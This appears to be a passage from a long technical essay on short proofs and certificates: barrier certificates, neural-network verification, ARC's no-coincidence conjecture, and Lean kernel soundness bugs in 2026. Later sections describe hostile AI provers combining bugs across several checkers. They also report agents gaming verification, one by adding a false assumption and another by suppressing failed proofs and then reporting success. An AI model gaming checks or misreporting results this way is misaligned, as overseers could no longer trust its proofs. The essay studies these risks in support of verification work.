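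Adding any axiom *A* that the old axioms can't prove also shortens some proofs by an amount that no computable function limits. For any statement *S*, the new system proves "*A* or *S*" in one step from *A*. The old system can prove "*A* or *S*" exactly when *S* follows from the old axioms together with "not *A*". If a computable function limited how much longer the old system's proofs could be, a program could decide which statements follow from the old axioms and "not *A*" by searching all proofs up to that limit. No program can do this for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, so no such function exists.

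The new axiom becomes part of the trusted base. If it is false, even a perfect checker can accept a proof of a false claim, so users have to choose the axioms themselves. Most mathematicians can easily accept the consistency of set theory as an axiom, since they already rely on it. An axiom that an untrusted AI system proposes to shorten a safety proof deserves far more suspicion.

Proofs about ordinary software probably rarely need axioms stronger than Lean's. But like stronger axioms, proof by reflection can shorten a proof at the expense of assuming more when it relies on the compiler, because the compiler must then be trusted.

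### Programs chosen because they have proofs

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This seems to cast doubt on the idea of proving programs safe.

To see why, suppose someone had a program that could always tell whether another program ever deletes a file. To find out whether a program *P* stops, they could write a new program that runs *P* with no access to files and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if *P* stops, so the first program could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed no program can do.

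A system that requires proofs accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including some that are safe, so it doesn't have to decide for every program whether it is safe. The producer can choose among many programs that do the same job and submit one with a short proof.

Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in set theory and deletes all the user's files if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the program never deletes anything, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this can't be proved in set theory. Someone who only wants the search can leave out the instruction to delete the files, which makes it trivial to prove that the program deletes nothing. If users also want a guarantee that the program finishes, the producer can add a counter that stops it after a trillion steps.

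It is sometimes possible to prove that a program never returns a wrong answer without proving that its complicated method works. A factoring program can use any method, including a neural network, and then multiply its factors together before returning them. If the product is wrong, it returns "no answer". A short proof about the last few lines shows that the program never returns wrong factors. The same approach works for any problem in NP, if users can accept that the program will sometimes fail to answer.

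Whatever true axioms people use, some functions can be computed for every input, but only by programs that the axioms can't prove always finish. Being free to choose the program therefore doesn't guarantee a proof that it finishes. This hardly matters in practice, because the producer can add a time limit. If a calculation takes at most a year, a two-year limit ensures that the program finishes without changing any answer.

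AI agents already make use of this freedom, as when those tested by Ye and colleagues replaced hard-to-verify algorithms with simpler, slower ones.

Hard cases can be common, however. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that large random formulas almost certainly have no short resolution refutation. For example, a large random formula with three alternatives per clause and ten times as many clauses as variables almost certainly has no solution, but almost certainly has no short resolution proof of that either. Programs differ from random formulas because programmers usually have a reason to think their code will work, and a proof can follow that reason. Fortnow also notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that do well on the problems people care about.

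### When the prover can't choose

Being able to pick a provable program helps only if the user will accept any of several outputs. If the user asks whether Facebook contains a group of 300 mutual friends, the prover can't answer about a different network. Pandey's question about the smallest circuit for part of the AES cipher is also fixed, because although a prover can choose which 88-gate circuit to submit, it can't choose whether an 87-gate circuit exists. Nor can it substitute an easier question when the user asks whether a widely used cipher has a practical attack or whether a plan is the best available.

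A bank can't replace all its software overnight with versions designed for proof, but code written without proofs in mind can still turn out to have them, as Claude's work on 123 open-source libraries showed. People wrote those libraries and had reasons for most of what they did. The proofs covered only selected security properties and averaged about 1.5 million lines per library.

A neural network is a harder case because training adjusts its weights to improve its results on examples, without producing any argument for why it will behave well on other inputs. Its owner could train another network that is easier to prove things about, but the new one might lack some of the first one's useful abilities. Even when engineers design a machine's controller with a proof in mind, they have to take the machine's physics as given.

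## Short proofs for controllers, plans and neural networks

Engineers who design a car's controller can choose when the car brakes, but not how far it travels before stopping. A proof that the car never hits an obstacle also has to cover infinitely many combinations of speed and distance. It can still fit on half a page by using an inductive invariant, the kind of condition that proved the array-reading loop safe.

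### Barrier certificates

For a physical system, the invariant usually comes from a function *B* that gives every state a number. *B* is a barrier certificate if:

- *B* is at most 0 in every starting state;
- *B* is greater than 0 in every unsafe state;
- once *B* is at most 0, it stays at most 0 however the system moves.

Take a car that is *d* metres from a parked lorry and moving towards it at *v* metres per second. Every half second, the controller either holds the speed constant or brakes, which takes 5 metres per second off the speed each second. It holds the speed only if *v*² + 5*v* ≤ 10*d*. The car starts at least 100 metres away, at no more than 20 metres per second, and never reverses. A state is unsafe if *d* ≤ 0 while *v* > 0. The function *B* = *v*² − 10*d* meets all the conditions:

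- Start: *B* is at most 400 − 1,000 = −600.
- Unsafe states: *v*² is positive and −10*d* is not negative, so *B* > 0.
- Holding speed: the car covers *v*/2 metres in half a second, so *B* rises steadily by 5*v*. The controller's rule guarantees that *v*² + 5*v* − 10*d* ≤ 0, so *B* is still at most 0 at the end.
- Braking: *v*² falls at a rate of 10*v* per second, while −10*d* rises at the same rate. The two cancel, so *B* doesn't change.

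The certificate is the formula *v*² − 10*d*, and the checker only has to confirm four pieces of algebra. At 20 metres per second, the car can hold its speed for another half second if it is at least 50 metres from the lorry, because that leaves at least the 40 metres it needs to stop.

A ranking function uses the same method to prove that something eventually happens. It gives each state a whole number that is never negative and falls at every step, so the process must end. In the array-reading loop, *r* is a ranking function. It starts at *n* and falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop ends after *n* passes. With invariants, barriers and ranking functions, the checker only has to examine one step from an arbitrary state instead of following whole runs.

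Sometimes no simple function meets a barrier certificate's main condition at every step. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes certificates that have to meet it only at every *k*th step, with a limit on what happens in between. The function can then be simpler, but the checker has to verify several steps at once.

### Sums of squares

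The algebra for the car is easy to check by hand. For more complicated systems, the checker needs another way to confirm that a polynomial is never negative. A common certificate is the polynomial rewritten as a sum of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*² is never negative because it equals (*x* − *y*)² + *y*². The checker multiplies out the squares and compares the result with the original polynomial.

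The certificate is a square table of coefficients, with a row and a column for each term that can appear inside the squares. For a polynomial of degree 4 in *n* variables, these terms are 1, each variable, and each product of two variables, for a total of (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2. The alternative is to divide each variable's range into, say, 100 intervals and check every cell of the resulting grid.

| Variables | Cells in the grid | Rows in the table | Different numbers in the table |
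|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 66 | 2,211 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 5,151 | about 13 million |

Checking that a table represents a sum of squares is far easier than finding the table. Standard methods do the check in time proportional to the cube of the table's number of rows. With 100 variables, this requires about 46 billion operations, which take a few seconds in rounded arithmetic and much longer in exact fractions.

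The growth is polynomial only if the degree stays fixed. With 100 variables and degree 6, the table has 176,851 rows and about 16 billion distinct entries. Some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares. The prover has to multiply these by another polynomial first, which raises the degree and makes the certificate longer.

### Systems with random disturbances

Wind and sensor errors often make it impossible to prove that a system never fails, but a certificate can still limit the probability. It is again a function *B* of the state, this time never negative. It is at most δ at the start and at least Δ in every unsafe state, and on average it doesn't rise:

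E[*B*(next state) | current state] ≤ *B*(current state).

A quantity with this property is a supermartingale. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this property to show that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most δ/Δ. To see why, let *p* be that probability and freeze *B* at the moment the system becomes unsafe. *B* then ends up at Δ or more with probability *p*, so its average is at least *p*Δ. Since the average started at no more than δ and can't have risen, *p* ≤ δ/Δ.

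Imagine a drone hovering 10 metres from a fence. Each second, the wind pushes it one metre closer with probability 1/3, and otherwise it moves one metre away. Let *B* be (1/2)ᵏ when the drone is *k* metres from the fence. Its average after one step is

1/3 × (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ + 2/3 × (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ = (1/2)ᵏ,

so it doesn't rise. *B* starts at 1/1,024 and equals 1 at the fence. The chance that the drone ever hits the fence is therefore at most 1/1,024, however long it flies.

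This works because the drone can drift away for good. If a tether kept it within 20 metres of the fence, bad luck would eventually bring it down, and no supermartingale could give a useful bound. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a suitable supermartingale may not exist and uses a weaker condition, which lets *B* rise on average by up to a constant *c* at each step. If *B* starts at no more than γ and is at least 1 in unsafe states, the probability of failure within *T* steps is at most γ + *cT*, according to *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018).

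Suppose the tethered drone stays where it is when it tries to move outward at 20 metres. Then *c* is about 0.0000003, and the bound for an hour's flight is about 0.2%. After about 36 days, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

Such bounds can be much higher than the true probability, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that a certificate avoids the exhaustive calculation needed to find the exact probability. Engineers can also train a neural network to act as *B*, as in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), though the checker must then confirm inequalities about that network.

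### Plans

A plan is its own certificate that the goal can be reached. The checker starts from the initial state, confirms that each action is allowed, updates the state after each one, and confirms that the final state meets the goal. A plan with 1,000 actions takes 1,000 action checks, however long the planner took to find it.

Showing that no plan exists is harder. In the 15-puzzle, 15 numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one gap. No sequence of moves leads from the solved puzzle to the same arrangement with tiles 14 and 15 exchanged. A computer could prove this by listing every position reachable from the start, but there are about ten trillion.

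A much shorter proof uses a chessboard colouring of the squares. Each move swaps the gap with a tile and moves it to a square of the other colour, so the gap is back on its original colour only after an even number of swaps. The target has the gap in its original place but differs from the start by swapping two tiles, which is an odd number of swaps. No arrangement can result from both an even and an odd number of swaps, so the target cannot be reached.

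In 2017, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert turned this kind of argument into a general certificate. It describes a set of states that contains the start but no goal, and that no action leads out of. In 2018 they added a proof system that builds such results from smaller ones. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* describes the two forms as covering very diverse planning algorithms. The description of the set must also be easy to work with, because if it is an arbitrary logical formula, the claim that no action leads out of the set is a coNP claim, and proving it may require a refutation from a SAT solver.

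To prove that a plan with cost 30 is optimal, a prover can show that no plan has a cost of 29 or less. It can also supply a lower bound on the remaining cost from each state. In the 15-puzzle, for example, each move slides one tile one square, so if the tiles' distances from their destinations add up to 30 squares, at least 30 moves are necessary. This proves that a 30-move solution is optimal. If the shortest solution has 40 moves, the prover needs a better bound, and finding one may require going through a vast number of positions.

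The planning researchers Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson listed five properties that certificates of optimality should have. The certificates should be sound and complete, many kinds of planners should be able to produce them, producing them should add at most polynomial work, and checking them should take polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate. A certificate can still be exponentially long if the planner's search was.

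*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this work to actions that take time, using a checker that is itself verified. When a problem involves controlling continuous quantities as well as making discrete choices, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method for such problems that gives only approximate answers over a limited period.

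### Proofs about neural networks

Verifying a neural network means proving that a property holds for every input in some set, for example that no small change to a photo alters its label. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this is NP-hard in general, though verifiers have improved rapidly.

Many networks consist largely of neurons that compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with 0. Suppose one such neuron is applied to *x* and another to −*x*, where *x* is between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that their outputs never add up to more than 1. Each output can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives only a limit of 2. A branch-and-bound proof splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second output is 0 and the sum is *x*. Otherwise, the first output is 0 and the sum is −*x*. The sum is at most 1 in both cases.

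The certificate is a tree of cases with a bound for each. Once a case fixes which neurons output 0, the network is linear there, and Farkas multipliers can prove the bound. At worst, each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so verifiers try to settle most branches early. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes provable limits for every neuron, layer by layer.

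These proofs usually cover only inputs close to one example, so a proof about one photo of a stop sign doesn't apply to another photo. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same local approach to the inside of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its method can certify, for instance, that the parts of the input receiving the most attention stay the same under every small disturbance.

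Adding more examples doesn't easily turn local evidence into a general guarantee. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many labelled examples are needed to rule out every other function that a transformer of a given size could compute. A polynomial number is enough for some functions, but the same function can need exponentially many if the architecture is slightly enlarged, including one extra attention head. A short certificate for a network's overall behaviour will therefore probably have to use its weights.

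### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved results about all of a network's inputs at once. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs right.

The researchers studied the weights and worked out the method the models had learned. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. This made a shorter proof possible, because the researchers could show that a model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proof then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of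 four.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this kind. The second is a run of that calculation on a particular model's weights, and the number of operations in the run serves as the length of the proof. This method resembles proof by reflection.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
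| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 more points. The shorter proofs take the worst case for different parts of the model separately, even when those parts depend on the same number, so they allow for combinations that can't occur. The refinement moves most of the shared dependence into one part, which removes much of this error.

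Gross and colleagues found the same tradeoff between proof length and tightness of the bound across 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter when the model matched the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle was noise, the small, irregular contributions from the weights that the simple attention pattern leaves out. These barely affect the model, but when the researchers approximated several matrices separately, the proof had to assume that all the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed nothing about accuracy. Multiplying the matrices together avoids this, but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse with every layer.

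Even a tight bound on average accuracy is a weak safety guarantee. A model that is right 99.92% of the time still gets about 13,000 of these inputs wrong, and the proof doesn't limit how bad those errors are.

Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe a network's activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. The proof treats each feature separately, so its error depends on how much the features interact. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the input to a typical neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's description about 20% less accurate. The method now gives meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but still not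 for the whole model.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been trying to make such arguments precise. ARC starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

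The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3*n* bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 10, there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have no such cases for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

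The conjecture states that a polynomial-time checker exists with two features:

- for every circuit with the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

If the checker could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Allowing the checker some mistakes makes the conjecture more plausible, but then an accepted explanation isn't a proof.

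ARC gives an example of a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest. This structure raises the chance that the circuit has the property from almost zero to about 37%. The checker has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, but it may be unable to tell them from the roughly 63% that don't. An untrusted prover that can choose the circuit could deliberately choose one of this kind that lacks the property.

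*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) takes a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson look for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because a striking pattern is unlikely only in such networks. They find that near-independence depends on whether the function each neuron applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. They propose testing the conjecture on these networks, using the property that a given set of inputs never makes all the outputs negative. They argue that rare behaviour probably leaves detectable structure if the conjecture is true, and that networks nobody can explain may be common if it is false.

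The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of predicting a network's outputs from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer events. But the method doesn't guarantee a limit on the error of its estimates for any particular network, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack.

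Using that structure is still the hard part. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview from 2026, says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It also warns that, as most cryptographers believe, someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals no more than running it. Explaining the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as it appears during training. This wouldn't help someone who receives finished weights from a source they don't trust.

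### Claims about the physical world

The proof about the car assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. On a wet road they might reduce it by only 3, in which case the proof would still be valid but would not apply to the car. The car would then need 67 metres to stop instead of 40, and could hit the lorry at about 45 kilometres per hour.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, centres on this gap. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineered system in use today comes with a proof about its effects on the world. Engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in a computer on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they didn't prove that the spacecraft would land safely. No maker of driverless cars has a proof that its cars won't crash, despite strong reasons to want one.

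The threats that worry people most are much harder to model than a car. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was about the limit. The model would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, as it since has, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the missing models. Even with a perfect model and a valid proof, users would have to confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, which could require continually inspecting it down to its circuits.

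Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can give an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the temperature, and it can allow for a range of starting conditions instead of requiring complete data. Martinez Suñe adds that a specification can permit a small probability of harm, so the framework doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

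Suppose the car model's only assumption about the brakes is that they reduce speed by at least 3 metres per second every second. The function *v*² − 6*d* is then a barrier for every braking strength of 3 or more, provided the controller holds the car's speed only when *v*² + 3*v* ≤ 6*d*. The drawback is that a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road has to brake when it comes within 77 metres of an obstacle, although 50 metres would have been enough.

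Ammann also proposes a simple backup controller. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the advanced AI's next action, not that the AI itself is safe. With a rule that also accounts for acceleration, a neural network that nobody understands could drive the car until the rule requires braking. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they differed. The switch could come too late, for example if the monitor detected the wet road only when the car braked with 40 metres left.

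For viruses, Ammann suggests a cautious model that checks only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejects the virus if so. She acknowledges that this would also reject some useful gene therapies and is too hard at present. It also leaves out other routes to harm, such as Dickson's example of someone using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence into human cells. Omohundro, commenting on her post, says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that nobody can make a synthesis machine produce anything else. This removes most of the biology from the proof, but it also blocks every harmless sequence that the board hasn't reviewed.

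A sceptic who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted replied that it is "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both correct and useful. Another commenter asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and software. Dickson's objection therefore holds for many of the threats in Tegmark and Omohundro's original proposal, including persuasion. It is much weaker where engineers already understand a machine's physics well enough to set safe limits.

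### Which claims have compact certificates

| Claim | Certificate | Length | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan reaches its goal | The plan | One line per action | Follows the plan once |
| A program or controller never enters a bad state | Invariant or barrier | Short if a simple pattern separates safe from unsafe states | Examines one step from any state |
| A loop finishes | Ranking function | Short if some simple quantity always falls | Examines one step from any state |
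| A random system rarely fails | Supermartingale | Often short, but the bound may be loose | Compares averages over one step |
| No plan exists, or none is cheaper | Closed set of states, or lower bounds on cost | From a few lines to an exponentially long list | Tests every kind of action |
| Small changes to one input don't alter a network's answer | Tree of cases with bounds | Can double with each undecided neuron | Checks every case |
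| A network is accurate over all its inputs | Calculation from its weights | Short with useful bounds only for very small networks so far | Repeats the calculation |
| An action does no harm in the physical world | Any of the above, plus a world model | Depends on the model | Checks the proof, but can't check the model |

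## How an output can pass the check and still fail its purpose

A certificate can mislead its users if a mistake in the checker lets through a proof of something false, or if a valid proof establishes something other than what they wanted proved. The second problem can come from a wrong model of the physical world, but also from a wrong definition in pure mathematics. Lean's users ran into both problems in 2026.

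### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has never found an exception.

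On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, the independent checker later used on the Riemann proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" that the conjecture is true. Lean's developers posted a fix within about an hour.

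*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof relied on two unrelated mistakes, one in Lean's kernel and one in Nanoda. Lean's kernel mishandled definitions of structures that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. While simplifying such a definition, it could drop part of it without checking that part. Nanoda did check that part but left out a different test, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed their mistake a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so only an outdated copy of Nanoda accepted the disproof.

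Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner attributes the timing to the recent arrival of models strong enough to find such bugs. A release of Lean on 22 July had already fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. Running the kernel in a separate process prevents this, but it would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because in that case the kernel itself failed to reject a faulty definition.

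Some people suggested restricting the Lean features that let a program pass definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled proof files directly. Lean's designers treat everything outside the kernel as untrusted, so the kernel has to catch the errors.

The Collatz disproof passed both checkers with a single proof that exploited a different bug in each. An honest mistake would hardly ever do this, but a capable prover could search every checker for bugs and combine the ones it found. Extra checkers therefore give less protection against a hostile prover than against accidents. They also help less if they share code or ideas. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied how the kernel handles these definitions.

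### More checkers and smaller kernels

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more bugs using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The system found several more in the official kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them.

That result partly answers a criticism from Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later there were several such cases, though they were found through a deliberate search rather than in a theorem that anyone was relying on.

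Paulson's main objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's developers built recursive functions and tree-like data types from a few basic principles, using code outside the kernel. A mistake in that code may make a construction fail, but it can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has special rules for such data types, and a mistake in applying them can make false statements provable. Paulson admits that building everything from basic principles is tedious, "like breaking rocks". For users who care most about soundness, he recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

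He also sees no need to store complete proofs, since a kernel can check each step and then discard it. This saves a lot of memory, but stored proofs are useful when users don't know the prover, because they can check an exported file without running the prover's code, as they did with the Riemann proof.

Lean's developers have kept stored proofs and are simplifying the kernel. Arthur Adjedj is reworking the rules it applies and writing simpler kernels. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that now includes tests based on the Collatz bug. Since October 2026, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and a single command runs a user's proof through all of them.

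### Kernels with a proof of their own

Two of the four, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs about themselves. The theorem about con-leche, which Claude wrote along with its proof, is that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to every Lean object so that all the accepted theorems are true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche's algorithm never accepts one. A mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made this theorem impossible to prove.

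The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which looks circular. If that kernel still has a bug, an AI-written proof could in principle exploit it. Users can reduce this risk by also running the proof through the other kernels, as they would with any other Lean proof.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so con-leche's proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding an axiom that infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory can't prove there are any. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of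 whole numbers. A Lean proof of a claim like Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore exactly as trustworthy as a proof from the extended theory's axioms.

A verified checker also depends on the software that turns it into a running program. Con-leche's theorem is about an algorithm, and a bug in Lean's compiler, or in the runtime library that handles text and large numbers, could make the program behave differently from that algorithm. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case from September in which Lean 4.33.1 marked a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The cause was a bug in a basic function for cutting up text, not in the kernel's logic.

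Con-ron guards against such bugs. Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and then prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura thinks they are very unlikely to share a bug. The Collatz disproof is a reminder that a hostile prover could also look for a different bug in each. But it would have to find those bugs in compilers and runtime libraries, and make both programs go wrong on the same file.

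A program can be proved correct and still have bugs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Claude helped test it with unusual inputs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result that the proved code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. The test did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime. The other let an attacker make the program stop working, which no one had written a specification to rule out.

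As of December 2026, Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit kernel bugs unasked, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. This is one developer's experience, though he is well placed to hear of such cases. Agents have used easier tricks, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites two examples. One model learned to satisfy a program verifier by adding a false assumption, and a coding agent used an assumption to suppress failed proofs and then reported success. An agent has no reason to look for a kernel bug if tricks like these go undetected.

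The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. For both, it recommends comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted file proves a statement the user has supplied. It also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### Four questions about a Lean proof

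In his post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof before believing what people say it proves:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Given enough memory, a computer can determine whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether another kernel agrees, but someone has to read the statement being proved to know whether it is the right one. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

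Buzzard illustrates this with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first glance. In ordinary notation, it states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Anthropic's version adds the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0.

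Mistakes that leave a formal statement true are more dangerous than ones that make it unprovable, which come to light quickly. In January 2026, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, quickly proved a Lean version of an inequality that mathematicians needed for a project on prime numbers. GitHub Copilot had translated the inequality into Lean, and the translation had passed Lean's check that it was well formed. But the statement contained *n* to the power 3/2, and Lean treated the division as whole-number division, in which 3/2 is 1. The term therefore became plain *n*, which for *n* = 100 gives 100 instead of 1,000. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) thought the fault was probably his own, for not carefully reviewing the translation.

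The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that it had presented as machine-checked proofs. Six kernels accepted all the files, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that comparing them with the site's English text turned up 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others now depended on the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. The site's pages hadn't listed this axiom. The files hadn't changed, but the new version of Lean had found a different proof of a basic fact about whole numbers, and that proof used the axiom.

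### Statements thousands of lines long

Some theorems need far more than two lines to state. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to Buzzard's Xena post, one proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

Another example is the company Axiom's formally checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the regular families. Most of these definitions aren't in Mathlib yet, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked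 them carefully.

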